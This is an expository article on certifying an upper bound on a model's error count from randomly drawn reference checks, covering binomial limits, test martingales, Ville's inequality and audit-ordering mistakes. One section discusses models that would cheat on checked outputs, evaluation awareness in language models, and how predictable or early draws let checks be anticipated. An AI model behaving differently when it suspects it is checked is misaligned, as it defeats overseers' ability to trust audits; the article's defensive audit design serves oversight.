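# Certifying a model's error rate from random reference checks

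## The problem and the statistics it needs

Random reference checks are a way to audit a model that produces more outputs than anyone can verify. The model takes few resources to run but is sometimes wrong. The auditor also has a trusted reference, such as an exact calculation, a stronger model or a human expert, but consulting it for every output would take too many resources. The system uses most outputs unchecked and selects a few at random, with a known probability, to compare with the reference. The auditor uses these comparisons to calculate an upper limit on the number of errors among all the outputs.

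Molecular simulation is one field with this problem. A simulation needs the forces on atoms to compute how they move. Calculating these forces from the electronic structure is accurate but slow, while a machine-learned model can predict them with a small fraction of the computation. In *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026) used random checks to bound how often the forces they accepted from such a model were off by more than a tolerance. Their bound doesn't depend on anything specific to atoms, so it works equally well for a classifier that a human expert audits.

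An accepted output is one that the system decided, before the random draw, to use. A check is a comparison with the reference that the draw triggers. Any use of the reference, for any purpose, is a reference call, and resource use is measured in these calls. A violation is an output whose error against the reference exceeds a tolerance the auditor fixed in advance.

### The running example

A system accepts N = 20,000 outputs. Each is checked with the same probability, p = 0.02, so the auditor should expect 20,000 × 0.02 = 400 checks. The actual number varies from audit to audit with a standard deviation of just under 20, and about 95% of audits will have between 360 and 440 checks. The auditor also sets an error allowance, η = 0.05, which is the largest chance he will tolerate of issuing a wrong certificate. If he repeated the procedure many times, at most one certificate in twenty should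 be false. The confidence is 1 − η, here 95%.

### What the checks count and what the auditor wants to know

The auditor sees D, the number of detected violations, but wants to know V, the total number of violations among the N accepted outputs. The violation fraction R is V/N. V and R usually stay unknown unless every accepted output has a reference result.

In one test, Kang and colleagues calculated reference forces for all 302 configurations of a simulated water molecule and compared several policies for deciding when to call the reference. A policy that called it at every fourth configuration made 76 calls and accepted the model's forces at the other 226, of which 21 were violations. So N was 226, V was 21 and R was 9.3%. A second policy trusted the forces whenever a committee of four models agreed closely enough. It made 72 calls and accepted 230 outputs, of which 70 were violations,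 so R was about 30%. A third policy rescaled the committee's disagreement by errors it had measured earlier. It made 75 calls and accepted 227 outputs, none of which were violations. These three policies made similar numbers of calls, and the researchers could tell their violation rates apart only because they had all the reference results, which a working system would not have.

D is a poor substitute for V. Suppose 100 of the 20,000 outputs in the running example are violations, so R is 0.5%. On average, the checks will find two of them. In about 13% of audits they will find none, because the checks miss each violation with probability 0.98, and 0.98^100 ≈ 0.133.

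These two quantities are often confused with a third, the probability θ that the model errs on a future input. R describes a finished record, while θ depends on the model and its future inputs. Even when inputs are independent, θ does not determine R. A model with θ = 0.5% will produce about 100 violations in 20,000 outputs, but 85 or 115 would not be unusual. If the inputs change tomorrow, θ changes with them, while R for yesterday's record stays the same. The checks provide direct evidence about R, but a statement about θ needs further assumptions, which the textbook result makes.

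### No errors in 400 checks

Take n independent checks, each with the same probability θ of revealing an error. The probability that all n come back clean is (1 − θ)^n. If θ is large, a clean run is improbable, and the auditor can rule out every θ for which its probability falls below η. Setting (1 − θ)^n = η and solving for θ gives the upper limit

θ_upper = 1 − η^(1/n).

For small values this is very nearly ln(1/η)/n. At 95% confidence ln(1/η) is ln 20, or 2.996, and rounding that to 3 gives the "rule of three", an upper limit of about 3/n after n clean checks. With 400 clean checks the exact formula gives 0.746%, the logarithm 0.749% and the rule of three 0.75%. Both approximations always overestimate the limit, so they are cautious. The error is noticeable only in small samples. With 10 clean checks, for example, the exact limit is 26% and the rule of three gives 30%.

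The rule is familiar in medicine, where James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out the reasoning in *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30. Surgeons were then reporting series of endoscopic operations with no deaths or complications, but a surgeon with 100 such operations still cannot exclude a complication rate of 3%.

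This limit is a special case of an older and more general one. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, began from the traditional practice of reporting an estimate with its probable or standard error. In modern terms, that practice gives the interval "estimate plus or minus two standard errors". For a proportion, the standard error is √(f(1 − f)/n), where f is the observed fraction of errors and n is the number of checks. When f is zero, the standard error is also zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%, whether there were 10 checks or 400. But a model with a 10% error rate gets through 10 checks without an error 35% of the time, and each time this interval would put its error rate at exactly 0%.

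Clopper and Pearson's limits avoid this by using the binomial distribution itself. For k errors in n checks, the one-sided upper limit is the value of θ at which k or fewer errors would have probability η. With k = 0 this is the formula above. With one error in 400 checks it rises to about 1.2%. Statisticians call such limits exact because their coverage (the share of repetitions in which the limit holds) never falls below 1 − η. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes the Clopper–Pearson interval as by far the most widely used exact interval and notes that some regulators insist on exact intervals. It also points out that coverage can be higher than 1 − η, which makes the interval wider than necessary.

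When the checks find no errors, a statistics package will probably report a higher upper limit than the one given here. A two-sided 95% interval reserves 2.5% for each end, but the error rate can't be below zero, so only the upper 2.5% applies. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that the interval therefore has 97.5% confidence. For 400 checks with no errors, its upper end is 0.92%, not 0.75%.

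*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* raises a Bayesian objection to the whole approach. It argues that an upper 95% limit, however prudent it looks, is a bad number to use in further calculations, and that it is better to state prior knowledge as a distribution and report the full posterior. The running example supports this objection. Multiplying the upper limit of 0.75% by 20,000 gives a budget of 150 violations among the next 20,000 outputs, while a uniform prior on θ combined with 400 clean checks gives an expectation of about 50. But the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone who claims to know nothing, gives about 25, and the article concedes that such priors can give conflicting advice. The upper limit is therefore the wrong figure for planning, but it has an advantage for a certificate because the model's supplier and its customer need not first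 agree on a prior.

### Where the textbook result stops

The formula 1 − η^(1/n) assumes that the outputs are independent, that θ is the same for all of them, and that the auditor fixes n before he sees any results. These assumptions are harmless in a hospital series, but they can all fail for a deployed model. In the procedure of Kang and colleagues, the result of a check may trigger retraining, so that later outputs come from a different model with a different θ. Each accepted force also moves the atoms and so determines the next input, which means that one bad prediction can lead into a region where the following predictions are bad as well. If the auditor doesn't fix n, but recalculates an ordinary limit after every check and stops when he likes the answer, his chance of being wrong rises above η.

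Dependence between outputs can make a bound on the model's error probability θ wrong far more often than it should be. In an extreme case, a model goes wrong at the start of a run with probability 5%. Every output in that run is then a violation, while the other runs have none. Over many runs, θ is 5%. But in 95% of runs every check comes back clean, and the auditor reports that θ is below 0.75%. The report is therefore false in 95% of runs, although the method is supposed to be wrong in at most 5%. In each of those clean runs the violation fraction R is zero, so the same bound on R would have been true. Much of the strength of random reference checks comes from bounding the violations in the record instead of the model's error probability.

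Real data may not be close to independent draws from one distribution, even when no model is retrained. In *Testing Randomness Online*, Vovk (2021) tested whether the order of a well-known collection of handwritten digits was consistent with such draws, with no retraining involved, and obtained a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The performance guarantees of mainstream machine learning assume this independence, so Vovk advises testing for it throughout deployment and retraining the model when it fails. This is sensible for maintaining a predictor, but it does not help an auditor who has to certify an existing record that includes retraining.

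### A bound that holds at all times

The auditor therefore needs a limit that survives dependence and retraining and that he may consult whenever he wants. The last requirement has an exact form. An ordinary confidence limit satisfies

for each time t: P(the limit is wrong at t) ≤ η.

A time-uniform bound satisfies

P(there is any time t at which the limit is wrong) ≤ η.

*Nonparametric extensions of randomized response for private confidence sets* (2022) compares the two statements. The ordinary limit allows a 5% chance of error at output 5,000, another at output 10,000 and so on, and these chances can accumulate. The time-uniform bound allows a total of 5% for the whole record. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes the difference as one of word order, with the phrase "for all t" moving inside the probability.

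Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, trace such sequences of limits back at least to Darling and Robbins in 1967. They also prove that a bound is time-uniform exactly when it holds with probability 1 − η at every stopping time, whatever rule the auditor uses to stop. Such a bound also holds with that probability at a time the auditor picks after seeing the finished record. Their general setting does not require the observations to be independent or to share a mean.

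This freedom makes the limits wider. Howard and colleagues report that one of their constructions stays within twice the width of the ordinary interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size, which is a modest increase. But not all of their general formulas suit an audit. The simplest one, adapted to yes-or-no outcomes, gives a margin of about ten percentage points after 400 observations at η = 0.05, which is useless to an auditor who hopes to rule out rates near 1%. The margin is this wide because the formula has to cover outcomes as variable as the toss of a fair coin, and rare violations vary far less. Howard and colleagues also give bounds that adapt to the variance, but for random checks one can go further and use a test martingale to build a bound from the known probability of the draw.

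### Test martingales

A gambler starts with $1 and bets on a fair coin. Before each toss he puts half of what he has on heads, at even odds. Heads multiplies his capital by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.5. If the first three tosses are heads, heads, tails, his capital develops like this:

| Toss | Result | Capital after the toss | Expected capital before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 1 × 1.5 = 1.50 | 1.00 |
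| 2 | heads | 1.50 × 1.5 = 2.25 | 1.50 |
| 3 | tails | 2.25 × 0.5 = 1.125 | 2.25 |

The last column always equals the capital he already holds, since the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1, and this makes the bet fair. A test martingale is a process of this kind that starts at 1, never goes below zero, and at each step has an expected next value, given everything so far, equal to its present value. In *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*, Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2009) interpret it as a measure of evidence. The gambler bets against a hypothesis, in this case that the coin is fair, and never risks more than his first dollar. If his capital still grows large, the hypothesis looks doubtful.

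A gambler can also change his stakes between tosses. The French mathematician Jean Ville, who brought martingales into probability theory in his 1939 thesis, described this idea again in 1955 in *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville*, available in English as Ville (2009). His gambler starts with one unit of money and may redistribute it before every toss, using the results of all earlier tosses. In one strategy, after r heads in n tosses, he puts the fraction (r + 1)/(n + 2) of his capital on heads and the rest on tails. If the coin lands heads ten times running, this turns $1 into about $93, although he had no idea at the start which way the coin might lean. For an audit, the important point is that fairness concerns only the next toss given the past, regardless of how the gambler chose his stake or what patterns the earlier tosses contain.

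### Ville's inequality

A gambler in a fair game may get lucky, and he may boast about his best moment instead of his final balance. In the example, the chance that he holds at least $2 after the third toss is 1/8, because only three heads in a row will do it. The chance that he holds at least $2 at some point during the three tosses is 1/4, because two heads at the start are enough, whatever comes third. This is the gap between an ordinary limit and a time-uniform one in miniature. Ville's inequality caps the larger of these chances. For any test martingale M and any η between 0 and 1,

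P(M ever reaches 1/η) ≤ η.

With η = 0.05 the threshold is 20. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 5%. This follows from Ville's inequality, which *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains as a sequential form of Markov's inequality. By Markov's inequality, the chance of having doubled one's money after a fair bet is at most one half, and Ville's inequality gives the same limit for the chance of ever having doubled it during a sequence of fair bets.

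To prove this, suppose the gambler stops when his capital first reaches 1/η, or after T tosses if it has not done so by then. Stopping is the same as staking nothing from then on, so the game remains fair and his expected capital after T tosses is still 1. He holds at least 1/η if he reached the threshold and at least zero otherwise, so his expected capital is at least 1/η times the probability that he reached it. Since that expectation equals 1, the probability is at most η. This holds for every T, so taking the limit as T grows extends the bound to a game without end.

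The "at least zero" step is essential. A gambler with unlimited credit can double his stake after every loss until he wins, which makes him practically certain to turn $1 into $2, whereas the inequality would limit that chance to one half. His winnings are balanced by rare but large debts, which a test martingale rules out because it can never fall below zero.

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) also calls Ville's inequality "quite tight", though it holds with equality only for a class of martingales that move continuously. In practice, capital moves in steps and the gambler tends to overshoot the threshold (in the example he passes $2 and lands on $2.25), so the true probability of reaching it is somewhat below η. Any such looseness makes a certificate more cautious than stated.

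To turn a bet into a bound on V, which he cannot see, the auditor needs a test martingale whose value depends on V. Kang and colleagues constructed one from V and the observed D. Its imaginary gambler stakes money only when an accepted output is a violation, and he bets on whether the random draw will send that violation to the reference. His capital stays below 1/η at all times with probability at least 1 − η, and solving that inequality for V gives an upper limit that is valid at all times with the same confidence. Because the bet is on the draw, it stays fair even if the model's errors cluster, depend on earlier checks, or grow worse after retraining. It becomes unfair if an output's chance of being drawn, given the history and whether that output is a violation, differs from p.

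## Setting up the checks so that the bound is valid

The gambler's bet in the previous section is fair only if every violation has the same known probability p of being checked. V must also be a definite count, and the threshold 1/η must be set before the game begins, because Ville's inequality applies to a threshold chosen in advance. The order of steps in an audit protects these conditions.

In the running example, a record with no detections supports the claim that V is at most 148. We derive this number in the next section and use it here to show when a mistake leads to a false certificate.

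### The order of operations

1. The auditor fixes the tolerance and the reference. If he skips this step, "violation" has no settled meaning, V is not a definite count, and he can adjust the definition until the detections disappear.

2. He fixes p, η and the kind of certificate. Kang and colleagues give one certificate that holds only until the first detection and another that survives detections but sets a higher limit on a clean record. An auditor who waits for the results and then picks whichever suits them, with a 5% allowance for each, can be wrong in up to 10% of audits. To keep both options open he has to divide the allowance beforehand, for example into 2.5% and 2.5%. He doesn't have to fix N, since the bound holds at all times.

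3. The model produces its output and the system stores it. If the output can still change after the draw, its error may depend on the draw, and the bet is no longer fair.

4. The system decides whether to accept the output. Refused outputs do not count towards N or V, and reference calls on them do not count towards D. If this decision came after the draw, an operator could withdraw doubtful outputs whenever he saw that a check was coming. With 200 violations among the doubtful outputs, he would withdraw about four and leave 196 in the record, and the checks would find nothing.

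5. Only now does the auditor draw the coin, for instance by generating a random number between 0 and 1 and checking the output if the number is below 0.02. He does this for every accepted output, including those that look obviously correct. An output without a draw has no chance of a check, so the gambler has nothing to bet on.

6. If the coin comes up, he calls the reference, without exception. Suppose he skips half of these calls because the reference is busy. The real checking probability is then 1%, and 200 violations all escape with probability 13%, not the 1.8% that his calculation assumes. (A later section deals with references that give no answer.)

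7. He logs the result against the output as it stood before the check. If he logs a corrected output instead, D no longer counts the violations that the checks found, and the gambler's winnings no longer match the draws.

### Two statements of the independence condition

Most of these steps serve one condition. For every accepted output,

P(check | history, output, acceptance, error) = p.

Even someone who knew everything about the output, including its true error, should be able to say only that it has a 2% chance of being checked. Kang and colleagues state the condition in almost this form. Their coin must be independent of all the information that determines the current state of the simulation, the proposed force, the decision to accept it and the error of that force. They flip it after the decision to accept, when all of these are settled.

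The second statement comes from quantum physics, where a source emits states one after another and a user wants to know how good they are. Measuring a state can destroy it, so in each trial the user either measures the state or uses it, for example to generate a cryptographic key. Zhang, Seshadri and Knill (2026), in *An efficient method for spot-checking quantum properties with sequential trials*, make a "free-choice" assumption that the decision to measure and the quantity a measurement would reveal may each depend on the past, but must be independent given everything that happened before the trial.

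Besides independence, a bound requires that the auditor know the checking probability. In the basic version of their method, Zhang and colleagues assume that this probability is known and does not depend on the past. With this assumption, their condition leads to the same equation. They also treat the case in which the auditor knows only that the probability lies between two limits, and an adversary may vary it within them. In that case, the auditor can use the lowest possible value of p to get a higher but still valid upper bound on V.

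The two papers differ in when the draw may happen. The free-choice assumption allows the draw to happen before the trial, as long as it doesn't influence the state that the source then emits. Drawing after the trial guarantees independence, and so does keeping an early draw secret until the system has accepted the output. The late draw is easier to defend, because an outsider can verify the order from timestamps but would have to trust that an early draw stayed secret.

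They also differ in what they count. Kang and colleagues bound the violations among all accepted outputs, checked or not, because a checked force still moves the atoms. Zhang and colleagues bound a total over the unchecked trials only, because a measured state may be gone. But a state that nobody measured may have no definite measurement result. An ordinary audit doesn't have this difficulty, since a classifier's unchecked answer is already right or wrong according to a fixed reference. Zhang and colleagues can avoid the difficulty by bounding the expected results instead, and they prove that the limit is the same in both cases.

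### What may depend on what

The condition restricts the coin but puts almost no limits on the model. Outputs may depend on each other, the error rate may drift, developers may retrain the model on labels from the checks, and the system may accept fewer outputs after a check finds an error.

Suppose a check in the running example finds a violation at output 5,000. The developers retrain the model, but its violation rate rises from 0.5% to 3%, so the remaining 15,000 outputs contain about 450 violations instead of 75. Each violation still has a 2% chance of being checked, and the random draw still happens after the system accepts the output, so the gambler's bet on each one is as fair as before. The extra violations increase both V and the expected number of detections.

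Earlier methods for quantum spot-checks required stronger assumptions. According to Zhang and colleagues, some used inequalities for sampling from a population that exists in full before the checks begin, and applying these to a sequence of trials required an additional assumption, such as a device without memory. Another method allowed the trials to differ but required them to be independent. A model that learns from its checks doesn't meet these assumptions, because earlier trials affect later ones.

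The bound on V also holds when the feedback is unhelpful. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) presents a method for choosing which AI decisions to audit. One of its guarantees limits the expected share of errors that escape an audit, and this guarantee depends on the assumption that an audit can only reduce the number of future errors. The assumption is plausible when feedback improves the system, but the retraining in the example above would violate it.

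Kang and colleagues tested their bound on simulated records with feedback, where a detected violation temporarily lowered both the risk of further violations and the acceptance rate. They ran 20,000 records of 1,024 steps each, with p = 0.10 and η = 0.05, and counted a record as a failure if the bound was wrong at any step. The bound failed in 682 records, or 3.4%, which is within the 5% allowance. On average, violations made up 74.5% of the simulated model's accepted outputs, and the upper limit at the end was 99.2%. The test therefore supports the validity of the bound under feedback, but because the simulated model was very poor, it gives little evidence of how tight the bound would be for a good model.

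The result of a check may influence any later output, but not the output being checked. If a system produces outputs in batches and can still revise a batch, the auditor has to wait until the batch is final before drawing any of its coins.

### Mistakes that make the certificate false

Checking every fiftieth output from a random starting point gives each output a 2% chance of being checked, but the draws are not independent, so the bound can fail. Suppose the system works in batches of 50 and a bug spoils the first output of each batch, which makes 400 violations. With probability 1/50 the auditor starts at the spoiled position and finds all 400. Otherwise he finds none, so he falsely certifies "at most 148" violations in 98% of audits. If each output were checked independently with probability 2%, the chance of missing all 400 would be about 1 in 3,200. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing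 and Assurance Standards and Guidance* warns that an auditor who selects every 50th item has to make sure the interval doesn't coincide with a pattern in the population. An auditor of a model can rarely establish this, but doesn't need to if a separate random number decides whether each output is checked.

Checking only the outputs that look suspicious can produce a false certificate, even though it seems a better use of scarce reference calls. Suppose the auditor uses his 400 checks on outputs about which the model reports low confidence, and all of these are correct, but there are 300 violations among the confident outputs. He finds no violations and so issues a false certificate. The water simulation in the previous section shows that this can happen, since many of the forces on which the committee agreed were violations. Chartered Accountants Ireland classes selection by judgment as non-statistical,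 and reserves the term statistical sampling for methods in which every item has a known probability of selection. An auditor may still favour suspicious outputs if he records each probability before the draw, which a later section explains. He may also examine as many suspicious outputs as he likes outside the draw, as long as he still tosses the coin for each of them and keeps the extra results out of D.

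Systems often make the draw early for practical reasons. A system might make it when a request arrives and flag the requests to be checked, so that it can save the data that the reference will need. If flagged requests also run with more computing time or on a different server, their outputs may be better than the rest, even if nobody intended this. Suppose that none of the 400 flagged outputs is a violation, but 2% of the other 19,600 are. The record then contains 392 violations, and the checks cannot find any of them. A seeded random number generator can cause the same problem if the model or its operators can work out the seed, because they can then predict every draw.

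It is sensible to replace a wrong output after a check exposes it, but the auditor must still count it as a violation. In a record with 1,000 violations, the checks find about 20. If he replaces those outputs with the reference results and logs them as correct, D is zero however bad the model is, and he certifies at most 148 violations in a record that still contains about 980. He can avoid this error by keeping a separate log of the outputs before correction. Kang and colleagues say that their theorem applies to such a log when a protocol replaces checked forces. Users still benefit from the corrections because the delivered record contains only V − D violations, and any upper limit on V also applies to that number. In one of their experiments, a check corrects the force before the simulation continues. For that experiment they report the errors in the unchecked intervals, and they test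 the bound in the separate simulation described above, which keeps every original outcome.

Changing the tolerance after the checks can invalidate the bound, because the draws then determine which outputs count as violations. Suppose the outputs fall into 20 categories, each containing 150 outputs with errors between 1% and 2%. The auditor starts with a tolerance of 1%, then relaxes it to 2% in every category where a check has found a violation, so D becomes zero. The checks miss all 150 violations in a given category with probability 4.8%, and they do so in at least one of the 20 categories with probability 63%. When that happens, at least 150 violations remain under the revised tolerances, so the certificate of at most 148 is false. If the auditor is unsure which tolerance he will need, Kang and colleagues allow him to list several in advance and divide η among them. With five tolerances,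 each given a 1% share of the error probability η, the limit when the checks find no violations rises from 148 to 227.

### No chance to behave differently on checked outputs

If the auditor flips a coin to decide whether to check an output only after the model has produced it, the model cannot do better on checked outputs than on unchecked ones, because the choice of which to check has not yet been made. This holds even for a model that would cheat if it could. Even if the model has the information that the auditor checks 2% of its outputs, it can lower its risk of detection only by committing fewer violations.

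A staged test gives no such protection, because its items are separate from the real work and may look different. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations could tell evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). This does not by itself establish that the models act on that information.

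The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that a model's suspicion that it is being tested, when prompted by the tasks, matters less if test and deployment tasks have the same distribution, since the model would be just as suspicious in deployment. Random checks meet this condition because the checked outputs are a random sample of the real work.

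The same principle works against deliberate fraud. *SciCheck* (2026) is a framework for verifying that someone carried out the training run he claims. He first commits to the saved states of the run. A verifier then draws k segments to recompute, using randomness that he cannot predict. If he fabricated a share s of the segments, he passes with probability at most (1 − s)^k. With ten draws, this bound is 35% when a tenth of the run is fabricated and 0.1% when half of it is. In the experiments with a tenth fabricated, between 31% and 49% of runs passed. The highest rate was 22 passes in 45 runs, and in 21 of those 22 the draws missed every fabricated segment even though the forger had done nothing to avoid the draws.

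Random checks are harder to set up when the system being checked still has work to do after the draw. In *Randomness Certification from Statistically Hiding Commitments*, Merkulov and Arnon (2026) give a protocol for certifying random numbers from an untrusted quantum device. They draw the coin after the first phase of each round, but the device must then answer a challenge of 0 or 1. They keep the coin hidden and always send a 1 in the rounds they use, while test rounds receive a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. A device that receives a 1 therefore has to respond in the same way whether or not the round is a test. An auditor of an AI agent faces a similar problem if he draws the coin halfway through a task. The draw can influence any action the agent has not yet completed, so he should either wait until the task ends or treat each completed action as a separate output.

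## The bound while no violation has been detected

When the draws meet these conditions and no check has found a violation, the auditor can calculate an upper limit on V using only the checking probability p and the error allowance η. In the running example, the limit is 148. The auditor can derive the limit by tracking an imaginary gambler's capital or by multiplying the probabilities that individual violations go undetected.

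### A gambler who stakes everything

For a record with no detected violations, Kang and colleagues use a process that one can picture as the capital of a gambler who starts with $1 and knows which outputs are violations. He bets only when an accepted output is a violation, staking all his capital that the coin will not send that output to the reference. If he is right, which happens with probability 1 − p, his capital is multiplied by 1/(1 − p). If he is wrong, he loses everything and cannot bet again.

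At p = 0.02 the factor is 1/0.98, or about 1.0204. Over six outputs his capital might develop like this:

| Output | Violation? | Checked? | Capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 1.0000 |
| 2 | yes | no | 1.0204 |
| 3 | no | yes | 1.0204 |
| 4 | yes | no | 1.0412 |
| 5 | yes | yes | 0 |
| 6 | yes | no | 0 |

His capital M therefore depends only on V and D:

M = (1 − p)^(−V) while D = 0, and M = 0 from the first detection on.

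To see that the game is fair, suppose he holds M when the next violation arrives. His expected capital after the coin is

(1 − p) × M/(1 − p) + p × 0 = M.

He stakes nothing on a correct output, so his capital doesn't change. M also starts at 1 and never falls below zero, so it is a test martingale. The calculation uses only the coin's probability p, so it doesn't matter how the violations came about.

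The auditor can't calculate M, because he doesn't know V. But he knows from Ville's inequality that M stays below 1/η at all times with probability at least 1 − η. While D = 0, this means

(1 − p)^(−V) < 1/η,

and taking logarithms on both sides gives

V < ln(1/η) / (−ln(1 − p)).

In the running example, the right-hand side is 2.9957/0.020203 = 148.28. Since V is a whole number, it is at most 148. After 148 missed violations the gambler would hold $19.89, and one more would take him past the $20 threshold. For small p, the limit at 95% confidence is close to 3/p, which is 150 here. This approximation is cautious because it is always slightly higher than the exact limit.

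The formula does not include N, so the limit is 148 violations whether 5,000 or 20,000 outputs have passed without a detected violation. As a share of the record, the limit falls from 2.96% to 0.74%. The formula also does not restrict where the violations occur. All 148 could be among the last 1,000 outputs, which would make 14.8% of those outputs wrong. A long record with no detected violations can therefore have a low violation fraction even if the model had become much worse by the end.

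### The same limit without a martingale

Number the violations in the order in which they enter the record. If the record at some time contains at least v violations and no check has found any, then the coins for violations 1 to v must all have missed. The coin for violation 1 misses with probability 1 − p. If it does, the coin for violation 2 again misses with probability 1 − p, whatever the system did in between, and so on up to v. Multiplying these probabilities gives

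P(at some time D = 0 and V ≥ v) ≤ (1 − p)^v.

The bound is stated as "at most" because the record may never reach v violations. If the stream is fixed in advance and contains exactly v violations, the chance of missing them all equals (1 − p)^v.

The limit comes from the smallest v that brings this probability down to η or less. At p = 0.02, 148 violations all escape with probability 5.03% and 149 with probability 4.93%. The auditor can therefore certify "at most 148" with at most a 4.93% chance of being wrong, slightly below the promised η. The gambler is still useful because multiplying the probabilities of missing each violation no longer works after a detection. If he stakes only part of his capital, the resulting certificate remains valid after detections.

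The direct argument also shows why the auditor may look at a clean record as often as he likes. The claim "at most 148" is true until the 149th violation enters the record. He can therefore issue a false certificate only if the coins for the first 149 violations all miss, so looking after each of the 20,000 outputs doesn't create 20,000 separate chances of error.

Frequent looks can still raise the actual chance of error for a particular record. Suppose it contains 200 violations. If the auditor looks only at the end, he issues a false certificate only if all 200 go undetected, which has probability 1.8%. If he looks after every output, he issues one if the first 149 go undetected, which has probability 4.9%. But he doesn't know V, so even with a single look he has to allow for a record with exactly 149 violations, where the chance of a false certificate is 4.9% under both schedules. The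 limit of 148 is therefore the same for one look as for 20,000. Most time-uniform bounds are wider than their single-look counterparts because an estimate can become misleading repeatedly. That can't happen while no violation has been detected, because D stays at zero and V can only rise.

### How quickly the chance of a miss falls

The chance that the checks miss every violation falls exponentially with the number of violations. At p = 0.02 it develops as follows:

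| Violations | Expected detections | Chance of missing all of them | Gambler's capital if all escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 36.4% | $2.75 |
| 100 | 2 | 13.3% | $7.54 |
| 150 | 3 | 4.8% | $20.71 |
| 200 | 4 | 1.8% | $56.86 |
| 400 | 8 | 0.03% | $3,233 |

Doubling the number of violations subject to random checking squares the chance of missing them all. If the chance of missing all of 100 violations is 13.3%, the chance of missing all of 200 is 0.133 × 0.133, or about 1.8%. In every row, the chance of missing all the violations multiplied by the capital is $1, as it must be in a fair game that starts with $1.

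Because of this exponential fall, extra confidence doesn't raise the limit by much. The auditor can certify that there were at most 113 violations with an error allowance of 10%, 148 with 5%, 227 with 1% and 341 with 0.1%. Each tenfold reduction in the allowance adds about 114 to the limit.

The exponential form predates current work on auditing models. In *Another Note on the Borel-Cantelli Lemma and the Strong Law*, Freedman (1973) studied sequences of dependent events and compared the number that occur with the sum of their probabilities, each conditional on the past. He showed that the chance of one being low while the other is high is exponentially small. In an audit, the events are detections. Each violation adds p to the sum and each correct output adds nothing, so the sum is pV. If the record is clean despite many violations, the count is zero and the sum is large. Freedman also showed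 that if each probability is small and their sum is nearly constant, the count nearly follows a Poisson distribution. With 100 violations the sum is 2, and a Poisson variable with mean 2 is zero with probability 13.5%, close to the 13.3% in the table.

The 5% allowance applies to all audits, including those that end without a certificate. Suppose an auditor runs many audits, each on records with 200 violations. In 98.2% of them, a check detects a violation, so he can't issue a zero-detection certificate. In the other 1.8%, he certifies at most 148 violations, and every one of these certificates is false. The guarantee still holds, because far fewer than 5% of all the audits produced a false certificate. But a customer who sees only the certificates can't conclude that 95% of them are true.

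### Comparison with the textbook limit

For 400 clean checks, the textbook formula gave an upper limit of 0.746% on the model's error probability θ. In the running example, the limit on the violation fraction R is 148/20,000, or 0.74%. These limits apply to different quantities, but they are nearly equal because both are roughly 3 divided by the number of checks.

The two limits also differ in that only the textbook limit changes with the number of outputs checked. In the running example, the coins might select as few as 360 outputs or as many as 440. If every check is clean, the textbook limit is 0.83% with 360 checks and 0.68% with 440. The limit on V is 148 in both cases, because it depends on the known probability that each violation escapes checking and not on how many correct outputs the auditor happened to check.

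The two limits differ more at higher checking probabilities. Suppose the auditor checks each of 800 outputs with probability one half, again expecting 400 checks. Five violations would all go unchecked with probability 3.1%, so finding none supports a limit of 4 violations, or 0.5%. The textbook limit remains near 0.75%. The auditor's limit is lower because he has already seen the correct answer for about half of a finished record, while the textbook formula covers outputs the model has yet to produce.

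Kang and colleagues give an example from their own field, with p = 0.05 and η = 0.05. The formula gives 58.4, so a clean record contains at most 58 violations. This bound is useless for the first 58 accepted steps, since V can't exceed N anyway. After 1,200 accepted steps, it is 4.83% of the record. A simulation of that length needs 60 checks on average, plus the reference calls for steps the system refused. This percentage is more than six times the running example's 0.74%, mainly because it is based on 60 checks instead of 400.

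In this example, up to 58 of the forces that moved the atoms may have been off by more than the tolerance. The limit doesn't measure how far off they were or how much energy they added to the simulated system. Kang and colleagues point out that the added energy also depends on the size and direction of each error.

### A simulation that came out above the bound

Kang and colleagues tested the zero-detection certificate on the same 20,000 simulated records they used for the certificate that survives detections. Each record has 1,024 steps. With p = 0.10 and η = 0.05, the limit is 28 violations, so the certificate is false if a record at any time contains 29 or more violations and no detection. The probability of this is at most 0.9^29, or 4.710%, by the direct argument.

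The event occurred in 1,012 of the 20,000 records, or 5.060%, with a 95% interval from 4.760% to 5.373%. The whole interval is above the bound, and the observed share also exceeds the 5% allowance. On its own, this result looks like evidence against the theorem.

The researchers therefore calculated the probability of the event without sampling. They tracked the probability of every possible state of the simulated system step by step and got 4.7101%, which matches 0.9^29 to within the calculation's rounding error.

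The agreement is this close because the simulated model commits violations so often. The true probability can fall short of (1 − p)^v only if some records would fail to reach v violations even if every coin missed. In this simulation, from step 113 at the latest, a record without detections has at least a 78.4% chance of gaining another violation at each step. The remaining 911 steps would add more than 700 violations on average, and only 29 are needed. Kang and colleagues prove that the true probability is less than 2 × 10⁻⁵³⁹ below 0.9^29.

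With a true probability of 4.7101%, the expected number of events in 20,000 records is 942, with a standard deviation of about 30. The simulation produced 70 more than expected. Kang and colleagues calculated afterwards that an excess at least this large has a probability of about 1.1%. That is unusual but not extraordinary, and it doesn't conflict with the theorem, which limits the probability of the event rather than its frequency in a sample. The exact calculation shows that this process practically attains the limit, so the observed frequency will exceed the limit in about half of all samples.

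The excess could also have come from a programming mistake. The researchers reconstructed all 20,000 records from the original random numbers and obtained the same events at the same steps. This makes a counting error unlikely, but it can't reveal a defect in the random numbers. A repeat with fresh seeds would test for that, and if the excess was due to chance, the share should move back towards 4.71%.

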